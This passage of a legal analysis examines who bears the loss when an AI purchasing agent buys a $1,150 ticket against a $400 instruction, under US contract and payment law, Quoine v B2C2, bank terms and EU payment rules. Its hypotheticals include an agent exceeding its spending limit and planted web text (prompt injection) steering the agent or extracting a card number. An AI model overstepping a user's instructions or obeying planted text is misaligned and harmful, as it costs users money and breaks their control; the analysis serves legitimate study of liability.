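Section 10 of UETA gives relief for some errors, but mostly not for those an AI agent makes. It lets individuals cancel the effect of their own mistakes in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. For example, the section could cover a buyer who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website with no confirmation screen. The buyer must notify the seller promptly, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and have taken no benefit from them. The seller can't remove this right by contract.

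In version (a), Ana's instruction was correct, but her own agent misread it. The comments treat an error by an electronic agent as a system error, so the general law of mistake applies unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught it. Section 10 therefore protects people much less when their own agent errs than when they make a slip themselves on someone else's system, such as the airline's website.

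The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed unexpected actions more directly in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

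Under this rule Ana would probably still have to keep the ticket, since $1,150 is an ordinary price for many flights and the airline did not know about her limit. She would have a stronger case against a seller that had received an order at a plainly absurd price. The model law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

### Trades at 250 times the market price

The fullest judicial treatment of mistake in contracts made between computer programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software that placed orders automatically. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update one of its programs, so the program lost access to outside market prices. Quoine normally made about 98% of the trades that kept the exchange supplied with orders, so the number of available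 orders fell.

B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had anticipated that the list might be empty, so he had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Meanwhile, Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, and the only substantial offers were B2C2's.

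Thirteen trades followed, at about 250 times the market price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 could not take advantage of it. The majority of the court rejected this argument. It found no mistake about the terms of the contracts, because both sides' programs had done exactly what their programmers intended. The customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. The judges compared this to a buyer accepting an honest seller's offer because of a third person's lie, which does not undo the sale. By the same reasoning, the false text in version (b) would not free Ana from her contract with an airline that had no part in it.

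The majority then assumed that there had been a relevant mistake and considered whether B2C2 knew about it. Because a program has no knowledge, the judges looked to its programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting by mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to exploit that mistake. They considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* notes that this period was longer than the trial judge had allowed, so a trader who discovers an error and leaves the software running can lose the profit.

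Boonen passed this test. The court accepted that he had set the price mainly to keep his software running and to protect B2C2 from unexpected events. The morning after the trades, he had sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently", which suggests he was not carrying out a plan. Quoine was liable for breach of contract. The court reversed a separate finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2, and left open whether bitcoin can be held on trust.

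Lord Mance, the only dissenting judge, would have adapted the rules of equity, which let judges relieve unfair results. According to the Singapore Law Review, his approach would allow a court to set aside a contract if the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances. This test does not depend on what a programmer had been thinking beforehand.

The majority's test would be hard to apply to an AI agent. The judges stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output and its behaviour could be traced to Boonen's choices. If an AI model sets a price during a negotiation, no programmer has chosen that price. The model's owner could then keep a profit from someone else's obvious error because no human on the owner's side knew enough to be blamed, and traders would be better protected the more they left to the software.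 Lord Mance's approach avoids this, but it gives traders less certainty about which deals will stand. It is easy to apply to a price 250 times the market rate but may be harder to apply to one at three times the rate.

### Could an agent own the money itself?

An AI agent can't own a bank balance, but some scholars think a company with no human members could own one for the agent to spend. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argues that US statutes on limited liability companies already allow this. A founder would set up a company and adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever an algorithm decides. The founder would then leave, and the company could still own property, make contracts and go to court.

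Even if every step worked, the company would own the money, and the AI agent would only control it, much as a director controls a company's funds. Bayern's plan is also open to challenge because it depends on contracting around the many statutes that dissolve a company after a set period without members. A bank's identity checks could also stop the plan, though a self-custody wallet would avoid them.

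Since 2021, Wyoming has let decentralised autonomous organisations (groups that run themselves partly through blockchain code) form limited liability companies, and the Marshall Islands passed its own law in 2022. Blycha and colleagues point out that these laws recognise the organisation, not any autonomous system inside it, and still require registration and human input.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, objects that entities run by algorithms could operate beyond the effective reach of regulators. A fine has little effect on a company that has moved its tokens elsewhere and has no owner or director to pursue. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh describe two ways to keep someone answerable: tie each agent to a legally responsible human, or make the agent a legal person with enough assets to pay court judgments. An ownerless company with no assets meets neither condition, so it would be the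 worst agent provider for Ana.

### What Anthropic tells investors

AI developers have begun to disclose this uncertainty to prospective investors. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, submitted a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its stock market listing on 26 October. In an amended version quoted by Blycha and colleagues, the company warns that the law of agency, product liability and professional negligence developed around human decisions. It says it is unclear when an AI agent's actions could "create binding legal obligations on behalf of the user or deploying enterprise". It also warns that it may face claims over an agent's autonomous actions even where the customer set up or supervised the agent.

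Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reported in September that an earlier version of the prospectus had already raised these issues. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, the company told investors that the liability caps in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate". It also said it was unsettled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else. The classification could matter to Ana because a seller of defective products may be liable without fault, while a service provider is usually liable only if it was careless.

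Companies write risk disclosures partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they tend to list every danger they can think of. Under section 14, an AI agent can already form a contract that no human has reviewed, which settles part of the question for ordinary purchases in the United States. The filing is better evidence that a leading developer doesn't know who will pay when an agent goes outside its instructions. Even Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who compares agents to tools, has asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a tool's unforeseen result.

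### What would settle the point

A court could settle much of this in a case where an AI agent broke a recorded spending limit, the seller knew nothing of the limit, and the provider had the money to pay. The judges would have to decide whether the limit affects the seller or only gives the user a claim against the provider. Ana's case is unlikely to reach an appeal court, since few people would pursue an extra $750 that far. A dispute between companies is more likely to set a precedent, as *Quoine* did.

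Legislators could act sooner by amending UETA to specify whose electronic agent the software is when one company builds it and somebody else uses it. The better rule would probably hold Ana to her contract with an innocent airline and let her recover the loss from the provider whose software failed to follow her instruction. The airline could not have detected the error, while the provider can test its software, add a confirmation step and insure against the remaining losses. If the order had included her $400 limit in a form the airline's system could read, the airline would have had no good reason to think Ana had agreed to pay $1,150.

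## Is a mistaken payment authorised? United States law

Even if the airline can hold Ana to the ticket, her bank might have to refund her. US law has three sets of rules for this, depending on how she paid. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 (EFTA) and Regulation E cover debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z cover credit cards. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has enacted, covers wires and most bank transfers by businesses.

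The table shows the most likely results if Ana reports the problem promptly. Each amount is the money she could not get back from her bank. In versions (a) and (b), she would still have a ticket and perhaps a claim against the agent provider.

| Version | Debit card or consumer bank transfer | Credit card | Wire or business transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The agent misreads her | $1,150 | $1,150, unless she wins a dispute over the purchase | $1,150 |
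| (b) Planted text misleads the agent | Probably $1,150 | Probably $1,150, with the same exception | $1,150 |
| (c) A thief uses the login | $50 at most | $50 at most, and often nothing | $1,150 or nothing, depending on the security procedure and the source of the leak |

### Debit cards and bank transfers

Under the EFTA, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person an access device (a card, code or other means of accessing the account), the person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank that they no longer are.

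The official commentary on Regulation E covers the case of a relative or co-worker who has permission to make some transfers and then makes others. The consumer is fully liable for the extra transfers unless she had already notified the bank. *AI in banking*, a guide from the banking software company Backbase, gives the example of someone who hands over his cards so that a friend can buy a sandwich, and the friend buys a Tesla. The cardholder can't ask the bank for his money back.

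Version (a) looks much like the Tesla case. Ana gave the agent her card and it spent too much. Her $400 limit doesn't help, because the exclusion depends on who received the card, not on what she told them to buy. Goodwin considers it largely settled that a user who hands credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible to the bank for the transactions that follow. Ana should still call her bank at once, because the agent's next purchase would be unauthorised once the bank had her notice.

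In version (b), Ana could argue that the stranger who planted the text initiated the transfer, using her agent much as a thief uses a stolen card. On that view, the exclusion would not apply, because she gave the stranger no access device. The commentary offers her some support, because it treats a transfer as unauthorised if somebody obtained the access device from the consumer by fraud or robbery. But she would probably lose, because the stranger never had her card. The agent had it with her permission and placed the order. The bank could also point out that Ana has a ticket in her own name, which may count as a benefit.

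A small change in the attack would reverse that result. If the planted text had made the agent reveal Ana's card number, and the stranger had used it to buy himself a ticket, he would be an ordinary thief and the bank would owe her a refund. Ana's protection therefore depends on whether an attacker tricks her agent into making the payment or into revealing her card number, and she can do little to prevent either.

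Version (c) is a theft of that kind, and Ana's share of the loss depends on how fast she reports it. If she tells the bank within two business days of learning that someone has stolen her login, she bears at most $50. If she waits longer, the cap rises to $500, but the extra liability covers only transfers made after those two days that a prompt report would have prevented. Suppose she discovers the theft on a Monday and doesn't report it, and on Friday the thief buys a second ticket for $900. She bears $500 of the $2,050 total.

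Ana must also report the first theft within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. If she misses that deadline, her liability has no cap for transfers the thief makes between the deadline and her report, provided the bank can show that an earlier report would have stopped them. Her loss on the single $1,150 ticket stays at $50. Many customers pay nothing, because the card networks promise zero liability for fraud.

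Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. Under the commentary, even a consumer who writes her PIN on her debit card keeps the same protection. If the dispute reaches court, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised.

The bank must also investigate if Ana reports an error within 60 days of the statement. It normally has 10 business days to decide, but it may take up to 45 days, or 90 for a debit card purchase, if it provisionally returns the money in the meantime. If it then decides that Ana authorised the payment, it must explain why in writing and can take the money back, so in version (a) she might lose her $1,150 again after three months.

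### Is an AI agent a "person"?

The exclusion applies only if Ana furnished her card to a person, which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, so if she gave her card to software, she could also argue that the exclusion does not apply and the bank must refund her.

But the word "person" also appears in the first half of the definition. A transfer is unauthorised only if a *person* other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent isn't a person, Ana herself probably initiated the payment, using the agent as a tool, which would make it authorised. If the person is instead the agent provider, which is an organisation, she probably furnished her card to it when she saved the number in her account there. The provider would then be in the same position as the co-worker who overspends.

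Ana wins only if the provider initiated the payment without receiving an access device from her. That argument might work if a card network issued a token directly to the agent, because Ana could say that the network furnished it. It would be hard to make if she typed her card number into the provider's website. Courts tend to interpret the EFTA in consumers' favour, so the argument might succeed, but it looks too weak to rely on. Colliander (2026) notes in *Bankerna* that no court or regulator has yet decided whether an AI agent counts as someone to whom the customer gave access.

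### Could the agent provider owe the refund?

Regulation E also covers some companies that don't hold the consumer's account. Section 1005.14 applies to a company that provides an electronic transfer service, issues the consumer an access device for her bank account, and has no agreement with the bank about that access. Such a company takes on most of a bank's duties, including refunds and error investigations.

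A provider that only stores Ana's debit card number falls outside this section, because her bank issued the card. The section may apply if the provider gives her a login or spoken passcode that she uses to have money pulled from her bank account through ACH, the US network for batches of bank transfers. The commentary gives a close example, in which a company issues a code for ordering transfers by telephone from an account at another institution. Following the ACH network's common rules does not generally amount to an agreement with the bank. A separate contract about access might, so providers that have signed deals with banks could fall outside the section.

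Even if the section applied, Ana would have to show that the provider made an error. She could not easily call the payment unauthorised, because the EFTA's definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes a financial institution's own mistakes. But the Act separately lists an "incorrect" transfer among the errors an institution must correct, and a $1,150 payment made on a $400 instruction is incorrect in the ordinary sense of the word. Her bank can answer that it sent exactly what the airline requested. That answer is harder for the provider to give, because it received the instruction and its software failed to follow it.

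This argument is probably Ana's best route to a refund under the EFTA in version (a), but it is untested. She could also make it against a provider that holds a prepaid balance for her, because Regulation E has covered most prepaid accounts since 2019.

### Credit cards

The Truth in Lending Act caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. She would often owe nothing in version (c), because the commentary on Regulation Z bars any liability when a thief used only the card number, as in most online purchases.

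For versions (a) and (b), the definition of unauthorised use is less favourable to Ana than the one for debit cards. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. State law decides whether such authority existed, so the difficulties of applying agency law to software arise again. The commentary avoids some of these difficulties by using Regulation E's example of a relative or co-worker who exceeds the permission that came with the card. The cardholder is liable for such use until she notifies the card issuer.

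Courts have enforced this strictly. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder had lent his card to a business associate and, by his account, told him to charge no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. The cardholder had also written to American Express asking it not to let the account exceed $1,000. An Alabama appeals court still held him liable because he had chosen to let the associate use the card. In 1991 a federal appeals court reached a similar result in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems*, where a pilot used a company's fuel card for flights the company had not approved. Neither case involved software, but in both, an informal limit like Ana's failed to protect the cardholder.

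If she paid by credit card, however, Regulation Z lets her dispute a charge for goods or services that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. She must write to the issuer within 60 days of the statement. The issuer then has two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days, to resolve the dispute, and she need not pay the disputed amount in the meantime.

Goodwin thinks this leaves consumers more room to back out of an agent's purchase, and adds that the merchant usually bears the loss in the end. Ana's claim has two weaknesses. First, the airline delivered the seat it had agreed to, non-refundable and for $1,150, so she would have to argue that she never accepted it. Second, the rule refers to acceptance by the consumer "or the consumer's designee", and the issuer could say that her agent was her designee and accepted the ticket at checkout. If software can't be a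 designee, she has a better case, particularly if she rejects the ticket as soon as she sees it.

This uncertainty is a risk for merchants. Goodwin warns that a customer who dislikes what the agent chose can describe her regret as a failure of acceptance. A merchant with too many disputed charges risks losing its ability to take cards.

### Wires and business payments

Suppose the agent works for Ana's small design firm and wires the $1,150 from the firm's business account. Article 4A governs this payment rather than the EFTA, which protects only consumers and also exempts wires. The New York attorney general has challenged how far the wire exemption extends in a suit against Citibank over consumers' online wires.

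A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a password followed by a one-time code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer must generally pay even if nobody authorised the payment order. An AI agent that holds the firm's credentials will pass the procedure whether it has misread an instruction or followed text that someone planted. The firm therefore bears the $1,150 in versions (a) and (b).

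Another provision of Article 4A could make version (a) worse for the firm. When a customer sends a payment order to a bank through a third-party communication system, the system counts as the customer's agent for sending it. If the system changes the order, the version it sends to the bank binds the customer. The drafters had data networks in mind, but a bank might argue that the rule also covers an AI agent that turned "no more than $400" into an order for $1,150.

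In version (c), the firm can shift the loss to the bank by proving that the thief was not someone it had trusted with its payments and did not get the credentials from a source it controlled. If the thief stole the credentials from the agent provider's servers, the parties would have to argue over whether those servers count as a source the firm controlled. If the firm lost that argument, it would bear the full $1,150, because Article 4A has no $50 cap.

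Businesses have one protection that Ana lacks as a consumer. A business can give its bank a written instruction restricting which orders to accept, and the bank generally has to show that it complied before it can hold the business to an unauthorised order under the security procedure. The firm could, for example, tell its bank to refuse any order from the agent above $400. The bank can decline an instruction that conflicts with their written agreement, so the firm would need to negotiate this beforehand.

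### The terms banks rewrote in late 2026

In October and November 2026, several of the largest US banks added terms about AI agents to their customer agreements. JPMorgan Chase changed its terms on 27 October. According to Colliander, the terms prohibit third parties from logging in with a customer's credentials, and a customer who gives an outside AI access anyway bears every loss, including losses from acts nobody intended. On the same day, Bank of America warned customers not to give their login details to agents.

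Citi followed in the third week of November. 송's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026) reports that Citi treats whatever an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if a hacker has taken over the agent or stolen the login from it. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) describes the change as both a warning against using such agents and a statement of who is responsible for them. PNC revised its terms in the same week, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message.

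Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on 24 November, are the most detailed. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the agreement as saying that an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank does not check the agent's transactions, and the customer bears the risk of manipulated inputs, as in version (b). The definition of an AI agent is wide enough to include a simple bookkeeping script. The notice that customers received, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (Wells Fargo, 2026), says only that the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as the customer's.

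Customers must also withdraw an agent's permission in good time, keep evidence that they did so, and produce it if the bank asks. According to American Banker, which Colliander cites, Wells Fargo appears to be the first bank to link liability to such proof. A spokesperson said customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the compliance company Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove they told the agent to stop but it carries on.

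Under Regulation E, the exclusion ends when the consumer notifies the bank. Any payment the agent makes after that is unauthorised, even if she can't prove that she also switched the agent off. If she told only the agent, the bank owes her nothing for the agent's later payments.

The November terms mostly extend to software a rule that Wells Fargo already applied to people. The previous version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force from May, made customers responsible for people they had appointed to use their accounts. It treated those people's transactions as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law provided otherwise.

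### What the terms can't change

The EFTA prohibits any agreement in which a consumer waives her rights under the Act. It also caps what she owes for an unauthorised transfer at the Act's own tiered limits. The Truth in Lending Act similarly caps liability for unauthorised credit card use. A bank therefore can't turn a theft into an authorised payment by calling it one in a contract. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both state that their terms apply only as far as the law allows.

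For a consumer, the new terms add little in version (a), because the law already puts the loss on Ana. In version (c), Citi's clause about hacked agents conflicts with the EFTA, and she should still get back all but $50. The terms matter most in version (b), where the law is unclear and the bank has written its preferred answer into the contract. A court would have to interpret the EFTA first and ignore the contract if the EFTA protects her. Many customers will never go to court, because someone who has read that she is responsible for a hacked agent may not ask for a refund.

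Business customers have less protection than consumers. Faisal notes that the liability limits in Wells Fargo's agreement "do not apply to business accounts". Article 4A restricts how far a bank can use a contract to change the article's rules on security procedures, so a clause that deems every agent's order authorised may not replace a reasonable procedure. The bank could reply that the business authorised the orders in advance by accepting the clause, which would make the outcome less certain than in any consumer's case over a stolen login.

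*Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 7 December 2026) reports that regulators are examining whether banks are unfairly trying to make customers responsible for AI agents. In 2024, the CFPB warned that putting an unenforceable term in a consumer contract could be deceptive, but it withdrew that guidance the following year. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) describes a wider split between federal banking agencies, which left agentic AI out of their guidance that year, and state attorneys general, who urged Congress to address it.

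### The banks' case and the consumer advocates' reply

The banks' best argument is that they can't see the mandate. A panel at a payments industry conference discussed this problem in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). If Ana's bank had to refund her in version (a), it would in effect insure another company's software without collecting a premium.

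Banks also say agents make fraud harder to catch. Speakers in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* argued that banks built their controls for human customers, and that software using a customer's credentials can look like either the customer or a criminal. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the bank Truist, said in the same article that banks have to stop every fraudulent transaction, while fraudsters "just have to get one through". Revell (2026) reports in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* that a coalition of global banks warned in September that shopping agents could expose card details and were developing faster than consumer protections.

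Consumer advocates can reply that Congress rejected much of this reasoning in 1978. It tied the customer's share of the loss to how quickly she reports it, not to how careful she was, even though banks could have objected that they did not choose where customers kept their PINs. That rule gave banks a reason to build better fraud controls. Groups such as the National Consumer Law Center have backed a bill, introduced in 2024, that would extend the EFTA to payments that a scammer tricks a consumer into making. By the same logic, a consumer whose agent is tricked by a scammer deserves at least as much protection.

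Advocates can also point out that "consumers approve goals, not every click," as the marketing professor Kacy Kim put it in remarks that Colliander quotes in Swedish. A contract term that treats every click as the customer's own ignores what the customer agreed to. The banks also aren't neutral, because they are building their own assistants, which Citi's new terms don't cover. They would also lose low-interest deposits if outside agents moved savings to whichever bank pays the most interest.

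Because Ana picked the agent, the banks have the better argument in version (a), at least while nobody sends them the customer's limits. The advocates have the better argument about attacks, because a customer can't protect an agent against hidden text or a breach on the provider's servers, yet Citi's clause would make her bear the losses from both. If banks had to refund these losses, they would have a strong reason to demand repayment from providers and to refuse those with poor security, though a small provider may have no money to repay them.

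### What a rule or a court would have to decide

Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services attorneys expect litigation and think agents could test the limits of consumer protection law. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade association for banks, has acknowledged gaps in the law. It worked with a law firm on a paper that covers these gaps among its main subjects, and *Agentic AI Payments* (Goldberg and Lynham, 2026) introduces that paper.

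Even a customer willing to sue over $1,150 might not get a court ruling. The May version of Wells Fargo's agreement requires private arbitration for most disputes and waives class actions, and other large banks commonly use similar clauses. An arbitrator's decision would bind only the parties. A test case is more likely to come from a state attorney general, a federal regulator or a customer whose contract has no such clause.

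The court would have to decide who initiates a payment when software places the order. If the user does, the payment is authorised, and a consumer has no claim against her bank in version (a) or (b). If the provider does, the court must also decide whether the user furnished it an access device, and whether the exclusion for furnished devices still protects the bank when a stranger has taken control of the agent. In a claim against the provider, the main issue would be whether a payment that breaks the user's instruction is an "incorrect" transfer. For credit cards, the court would have to decide whether an AI agent can accept a purchase as the cardholder's designee.

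The CFPB could settle several of these points without Congress by proposing changes to Regulation E and its commentary. It could treat an agent that exceeds its instructions like the relative and the co-worker, and a hijacked agent like the stolen card. It could also state when an agent provider becomes a service provider under section 1005.14, which would give Ana a company to claim against in version (a).

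The hardest drafting question is how to treat a limit that the consumer has given her bank. Regulation E lets a consumer notify her bank that another person's transfers are no longer authorised, but it doesn't address a notice that transfers above $400 were never authorised. *Martin* suggests that such a notice has little effect, but in 1978 a card issuer could not easily check every purchase against a customer's letter. A bank can now automatically decline payments over a set amount. If Ana had registered her $400 limit with the bank and it had paid $1,150 anyway, the bank could not argue that it had no way of knowing the payment exceeded her limit.

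## The same payment under European, British and Asian law

Suppose Ana lives in Madrid, and her agent spent €1,150 on the non-refundable ticket after she told it to spend no more than €400. Under European law, whether she gets a refund depends on whether she consented to the payment, while under American debit card law it depends largely on whether she gave someone her card. The European rule gives her a better chance of a refund but doesn't guarantee one.

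### Consent and proof in the EU

The EU's current rules come from its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since 2018. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank, such as entering a PIN or confirming in an app. She can consent to one payment or a series, and can do so through the seller.

If Ana denies consenting, her bank has to prove that she did. A record that someone used her card correctly may not be enough. Without proof, the bank must refund her by the end of the next business day, unless it reasonably suspects her of fraud and reports its suspicion to the authorities.

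She may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if somebody stole her card or security details, but nothing if she could not have noticed the theft before the payment. She bears the whole loss if she committed fraud or failed to keep her details safe, on purpose or through gross negligence. Gross negligence means serious carelessness, such as keeping a PIN next to the card where anyone can read it.

PSD2 has no rule on whether someone else can consent for the payer, so courts would probably turn to national agency law, which fits software badly. Ana's bank could argue that she consented to whatever the agent bought when she gave it her card. She could reply that she consented only to a refundable ticket for up to €400. PSD2 doesn't treat a payment as authorised merely because the payer handed over her card, so she could make this argument more easily than in the US.

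Even if she won that argument, she could still lose the money if she had given the agent provider her banking password. The bank could say that she deliberately broke her duty to keep it safe, which would make her bear the full €1,150 loss. A token that her bank issued for the agent is safer, because she breaks no duty by using it as the bank intended.

European banks would also find it harder to adopt terms like Wells Fargo's. EU rules void any contract term that makes it harder for a consumer to prove her case over a card payment, or easier for the bank to prove its own. A bank might try to get around this by writing into the contract that any order carrying the agent's token counts as the agreed form of consent. A court would then have to decide whether the term describes how Ana consents or removes the need for her consent. Business customers can agree to weaker protection.

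### Strong customer authentication

European banks must also check that the payer is who she claims to be. Without an agent, Ana's online purchase would go like this:

1. She chooses a ticket, and the airline's payment company sends the request to her bank.
2. The bank asks for two independent proofs from different categories: something she knows (a PIN), something she has (her phone) or something she is (a fingerprint).
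3. Her phone shows her the price and the airline's name. When she approves, the bank's system creates a code that works only for that amount and that payee.
4. The bank checks the code and pays. If the price or the payee has changed, the code fails and she has to approve again.

The link to a specific amount and payee, known as dynamic linking, stops a criminal from altering a payment after the customer has approved it. It also makes it hard for an agent to pay later. When Ana gives her instruction at nine o'clock, nobody knows the airline or the ticket price. By ten the agent has found both, but it can't supply Ana's fingerprint. If the bank contacts Ana at that point, she sees €1,150 on her phone and refuses. The agent's mistake then costs her nothing, but she has to be available to approve the purchase.

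David Tilbury, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, warns that agentic commerce becomes manual checkout again if the agent asks for confirmation of every small action. He also thinks it is unclear whether a bank should authenticate the consumer or the authority she has delegated to the agent. According to Freshfields, neither the EU nor the UK rules explicitly provide for authentication that a human does not start.

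### Ways to pay without asking again

Payment companies have several ways to let an agent pay without a new approval, but none of them fits Ana's flight well.

A payer can give a seller a mandate, authenticate once, and let the seller charge her later. Subscriptions often work this way. But the later charges must happen without the payer's involvement, and if the agent is Ana's tool, its click at the checkout looks like her involvement. Ana also can't give a mandate to an airline that nobody has chosen yet. The agent provider could take the mandate, charge Ana and pay the airline itself, but it would then be handling her money and might need a licence.

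Banks can also skip authentication for some low-risk payments. The current standards exempt online payments of up to €30, but the bank must authenticate the customer again after five such payments or a total of €100, depending on which limit it uses. Another exemption covers payments that the bank or the seller's payment company judges low-risk. Its highest limit, €500, applies only if that firm's fraud rate for card payments is no more than 0.01%, so a €400 ticket might qualify but a €1,150 one would not.

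Under the "trusted beneficiaries" exemption, Ana can ask her bank to put a seller on a list and then pay that seller without authenticating each time. This works for an agent that reorders groceries from the same shop. It is less useful for an agent looking for the cheapest flight, because the seller may not be on the list. The exemption itself sets no maximum price.

Pinsent Masons and Freshfields both describe a more general solution, in which Ana authenticates once and the agent receives a token as evidence. The token proves that she approved the agent, but not that she approved paying this airline €1,150, so the payment still needs an exemption or a mandate to avoid the dynamic linking requirement.

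If a payment goes through without strong customer authentication, the bank or the seller's payment company bears more of the risk. Under PSD2, if the payer's bank did not require this authentication, the payer bears no loss from an unauthorised payment, even if she was careless, unless she committed fraud.

### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU has nearly finished replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. The Parliament's economic committee approved the agreed text by 50 votes to 2 in May (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. As of 2 November, the regulation still needed a second reading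 in the Parliament, signature and publication.

The Regulation enters into force twenty days after publication, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Most of it applies 21 months later, as PwC explains. Banks will therefore work under PSD2 until at least autumn 2028.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets out the agreed text, which keeps the basic structure of consent, proof and refunds. It adds that a payment is not authorised if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the user's consent. It also tightens the rules on evidence. Before deciding that a customer authorised a disputed payment, the bank must invite her to explain what happened, and it can't treat her silence as proof. Customers will have 18 months to report an unauthorised payment instead of 13.

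The most useful change for Ana is that every bank will have to let customers set a spending limit for each card and each way of paying, either per transaction or over a period such as a day. The bank must refuse any order above the limit. A customer who raises her limit remotely must authenticate, and the increase takes effect after four hours unless she has changed or switched off the delay. If Ana reserved one card for her agent and capped it at €400, the bank would have to refuse the €1,150 ticket in all three versions. A cap can't ensure that a ticket is refundable, though, so the agent could still buy her a useless ticket for €390.

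The Regulation keeps strong customer authentication largely as it is, including the link to an amount and a payee. It adds one exception, which will let a payer authenticate once for recurring transfers of varying amounts that her bank makes when a payee requests them. She must first agree with the payee how often it may ask and how the amounts may vary. An agent could use this to pay for computing power from a regular supplier, but not to buy from a seller it has just found. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates national supervisors, will write new exemptions within a year of the Regulation's entry into force and could use them to address agents directly.

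The Parliament had wanted a much broader idea of consent, set out in a proposed recital that the final text leaves out. DIGITALEUROPE's *PSR* (2024) quotes the recital, under which permission would require the payer's intention "on the basis of full knowledge of relevant facts including amount, recipient and purpose". DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, objected that this made authorisation subjective. Ana did not know the amount or the airline, so the recital would have given her a strong claim in versions (a) and (b). It would also have cast doubt on nearly every payment an agent makes without asking, including those the user is happy with.

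### Ana's ticket in euros

In version (a), where the agent misunderstands Ana, the result depends on what she approved. If her phone showed €1,150 and she confirmed it, she authorised the payment. If the agent paid with a token and nobody asked her to confirm, the bank has to prove consent, and a court could decide either way. The bank's best evidence would be that she had given the agent general permission to buy, with no limit the bank could see.

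Even if Ana did authorise the payment, European law gives her another claim that the US debit card rules lack. A payer can recover an authorised payment made through the seller if the payer's consent did not specify the exact amount and the price was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. Courts consider the payer's past spending, contract with the bank and circumstances. Ana has eight weeks to claim, and the refund covers the full price, not just the extra €750.

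This right exists under both PSD2 and the new Regulation. It seems to fit Ana's case, because she named a ceiling but no price. The bank will answer that the agent accepted exactly €1,150 at the checkout and that its acceptance counts as hers. Banks can also exclude the right by contract in some cases where the payer gives her consent directly to the bank. If the bank asks, Ana must prove that €1,150 was unexpected, so she should keep a copy of her instruction.

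Version (a) would be easier for Ana if the agent provider were licensed to start payments through open banking. Such a provider may not change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the payment. She could claim from her bank, which would have to refund an unauthorised payment by the next business day and could then recover the money from the provider if the provider was liable. The provider, whose software made the mistake, would have to prove that, within the part of the process it controlled, the payment was authorised. It could still argue that the agent chose €1,150 with Ana's permission and that nobody changed the amount afterwards.

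In version (b), planted text misleads the agent. Under PSD2, Ana has much the same arguments as in (a). Under the new Regulation, she could argue that the stranger "modified" the payment. The bank could reply that no payment order existed when the agent read the text, so there was nothing to modify. The drafters recognise in a recital that manipulation can affect the "integrity of the consent", but they had people in mind, not software. The new refund for impersonation fraud covers only consumers whom a fraudster tricks by posing as their bank, whereas here the stranger tricked the agent with text on a travel page.

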